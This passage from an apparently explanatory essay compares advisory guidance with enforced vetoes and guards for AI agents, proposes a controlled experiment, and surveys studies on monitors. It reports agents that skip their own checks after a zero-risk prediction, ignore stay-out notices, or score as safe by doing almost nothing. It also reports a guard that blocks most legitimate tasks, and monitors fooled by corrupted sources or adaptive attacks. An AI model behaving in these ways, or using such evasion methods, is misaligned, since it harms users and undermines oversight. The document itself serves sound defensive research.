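| Send Mike the meeting time | The rule requires an act | Guidance, plus a check before the run ends |
| Never delete the customer database | One violation is too many, code can recognize it, and there is no acceptable version to steer towards | Veto |
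| Never pay an account that isn't in the vendor record | One violation is too many, code can recognize it, and correct payments still have to go through | Veto and guidance |
| Never send Mike the ID number | One violation is too many, a paraphrase can get past a filter, and Mike may be dishonest | Less data, plus a veto if another task needs the number |
| Never hint at why Emily leaves early on Thursdays | One violation is too many, and no program recognizes every hint | Less data, or human approval if the agent needs the reason |

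### Five versions of one agent

Wen and colleagues' guard and instructor differed in timing, force and content, so their privacy tests can't show which difference mattered. Running the same agent in five versions could help separate these effects.

| Version | Before the agent acts | After it proposes a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | The call runs |
| Guidance only | Advice | The call runs |
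| Bare veto | Nothing | The software blocks the call and returns an error |
| Veto with advice | Nothing | The software blocks the call and returns the advice the guide would have given |
| Guidance plus veto | Advice | The software blocks the call and returns the advice again |

Comparing the bare veto with the veto with advice measures the value of the advice's content. Adding early advice to the veto with advice measures the value of timing. Adding a veto to guidance measures the effect of force, although the agent then also reads some advice twice. An extra version can isolate force more cleanly by returning the advice after a forbidden proposal but running the call if the agent repeats it unchanged. *AgentLTL* (2026) includes a similar setting to measure how agents respond to redirection.

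The same language model should write both the advice and the verdicts, using the same policy and records. Verdicts will still have one unavoidable advantage, because the model writes them after seeing the proposed call. To handle this, the experimenters can run the model in every version both before and after the agent proposes a call, log both outputs, and deliver only the ones that version uses. The logs will then also show what the veto would have blocked in the versions without one.

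Keeping computing budgets equal requires a cap on tokens per task, because a blocked agent tries again and each retry uses additional tokens. A run that reaches the cap should count as a failure. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, counts runs that exhaust their revision budget as failures.

For each version, the experimenters should report:

- the share of runs with a violation, and the share that complete the task without one
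- false blocks, meaning permitted calls that the software refused
- tokens, money and delay per task
- how often the agent departs from correct advice, and how often it follows wrong advice.

The last item needs people to label the advice without knowing what the agent did next. Each task also needs several runs. When Sankar and colleagues added reasons to their guard's refusals, the success rate of their largest model fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only with bare refusals, it received no refusals in the run with reasons. The reasons can't have caused those 35 failures, and with one run per task, chance could easily explain them.

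### What partial versions of the experiment found

*EviACT* (2026) compares advisory and enforced checks on an agent that repairs software bugs. Programs check, among other things, whether a patch compiles and passes tests. In the advisory version, the agent read the results but could carry on regardless, while in the enforced version it had to pass before proceeding. With the same model, prompts and budgets, the agent fixed 72.7% of 300 bugs with advisory checks and 81.0% with enforced ones. The cost per bug was also lower with enforced checks.

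This is strong evidence that blocking can help even when the agent already has the information. However, a patch that doesn't compile is always a failure, so blocking it never rejects acceptable work. The result may not apply to a privacy guard that often blocks acceptable messages.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full design. A language model predicted the consequences of a proposed action. Agents ran under three conditions: without these predictions, with the option of asking for them, or behind a gate that blocked actions with bad predicted consequences and returned feedback. Each cell shows a safety score and a completion score, both out of 100, for office-style digital tasks.

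| Agent | No control | Optional advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer, while optional advice helped two and hurt two. But the agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of these runs, so the test is weak evidence about advice that reaches the agent every time. Runs with the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as runs with no control. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of runs confirmed both safe and successful for only one of the four agents.

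In Sankar and colleagues' data, agents given a bare refusal went on to meet the missing requirement and carry out the action in 5.5% of cases. When the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, the rate rose to 9.1%. Both rates are low partly because many of the blocked actions had no permitted version.

Models vary a lot in how reliably they obey a message that nothing enforces. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) placed a notice on a server telling agents to stay out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini always withdrew on receiving it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 55% to 75% of the time, and Llama 3.3 mostly failed to engage with it. These are older models, so the rates are out of date, but the spread is a good reason to measure compliance again whenever the agent's model changes. Repeating the guidance can help agents follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan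 and Ganhotra, 2026), a study of 21,120 runs by programming agents, found that periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan.

Agents also shouldn't follow every suggestion, because advice can be wrong. In *Under the Influence* (2026), good advice raised agents' average success by 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%, while malicious advice lowered it significantly. The agents could tell the two apart when they estimated the value of the suggested actions, but this didn't protect them from the malicious advice.

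### How much a second layer adds

Suppose an agent handles $N$ protected items, guidance keeps a fraction $g$ of them private, and a guard catches a fraction $c$ of the leaks that remain. The number disclosed is

$$N\,(1-g)\,(1-c).$$

The table uses $N$ = 10,000 and $g$ = 94.2%, the rate Wen and colleagues' trained instructor achieved on unseen cases. The guard's catch rates are illustrative.

| Control | Items disclosed | Share kept private |
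|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone | 580 | 94.2% |
| Guidance, plus a guard that catches 80% of the remaining leaks | 116 | 98.8% |
| Guidance, plus a guard that shares the guide's mistakes and catches 30% | 406 | 95.9% |

The weaker guard prevents 174 leaks. If it also wrongly withholds 2% of 10,000 items that were fine to share, it blocks 200 useful items. To reduce disclosures to ten, a guard would have to catch more than 98% of the leaks that the guide let through.

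The relevant catch rate is for leaks that still occur under guidance. A guard may catch 80% of an unguided agent's leaks because most of them are obvious, but guidance prevents many of the obvious ones, so the guard may catch a smaller share of the rest. The five-version experiment can measure this rate if the guard runs silently in the guidance-only version and the experimenters count how many of the actual leaks it would have stopped.

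### Why the guide and the guard fail together

Suppose Mike falsely writes that he has moved to payroll and needs Emily's ID number to pay her. The guide advises sending it because a payroll clerk may have the number. The guard receives the same message and approves the reply. Both models' reasoning is valid but relies on Mike's false statement, so the second check provides no extra protection here.

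*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) measured this effect with payments. Twelve monitors, built from small models from four developers, each checked proposed payments against one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's vendor record or the vendor's web portal. When an attacker corrupted one source, the monitors fooled into approving a fraudulent payment were almost always those that checked that source, and they came from all four developers. Across pairs of monitors, failing together had a rank correlation of 0.70 with using the same source and 0.01 with belonging to the same model family.

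Models also share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Mixing models helps somewhat. In one test from *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), four different Claude models jointly misread a teammate 7.5% of the time, versus 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus.

Different evidence is therefore likely to help more than a different model, at least against deception. A guard could look up Mike's job in the staff directory instead of taking his word. Zanolini's best rule approved a payment only if monitors reading at least two sources agreed to it. It was as safe as the best vote-counting rule, but blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. This approach suits payments because they have several independent records. For a favour between colleagues, the conversation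 may be the only record, and the agent may have to ask Emily.

### What zero violations means

A test without any violations still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If each trial independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

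By the rule of three, after 300 clean trials the true violation rate could still be about 1%, or 100 violations in 10,000 requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

Repeated runs of one task aren't fully independent. PolicyGuard's perfect refusal score came from 24 tasks with four runs each. Treating all 96 runs as independent gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, but counting each task once gives about 12%.

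The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Zanolini had a language model rewrite messages to persuade Claude Opus 5.5 to approve frauds, and none of 320 attempts worked. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the success rate, and Zanolini's slightly more cautious method gives 1.2%. Neither figure covers an attacker with a better method or a larger budget than the roughly $76 Zanolini spent searching for attacks on this model.

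### Signs of failure

Repeated blocked calls are the easiest sign that an agent is stuck. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when refusals came without reasons or hints, and 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions when they included both. Sah and colleagues found that agents recovered from a block at most 21% of the time, and almost never in complex retail tasks. Counting distinct blocked actions separately from repeats can show whether the agent is looking for an alternative or is stuck.

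An agent that acknowledges advice without following it is harder to notice because its written reasoning looks fine, so experimenters have to compare the advice with the calls that ran. Even a changed action doesn't show that the advice improved safety. In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, agents usually changed their action after asking for a prediction, but the diagnostic for whether safety improved never exceeded 20%. One agent treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to skip its own checks.

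An agent can score high on safety by doing almost nothing. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions behind the gate, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, the highest in the experiment, while its completion score fell to 13.7. Irrelevant feedback also gave a higher safety score than real predictions, but completion was about ten points lower. Adding a version with meaningless feedback to the experiment would therefore show how much of a gain comes from interruption alone.

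Sankar and colleagues' guard cut the success rate of direct attacks on a second benchmark from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Their setup gave agents no permission to change records. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed such changes, completion stayed at 75%. Harm can also move to a channel the guard doesn't check, such as the agent's written reply. Attacks through that reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without a guard.

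Good results may also vanish when attackers adapt. Zanolini wrote six attacks to break the combined monitors, and all six failed. A different attack, aimed only at Google's Gemma, made ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments. The other two both read the invoice, so the two-source rule blocked those payments as well. Adding a simple program that compared each payment with the vendor record fixed the problem, because messages could not influence its decision. Experimenters should therefore let attackers probe the exact control they face, and should repeat the search for attacks after every change to the guide or the guard.
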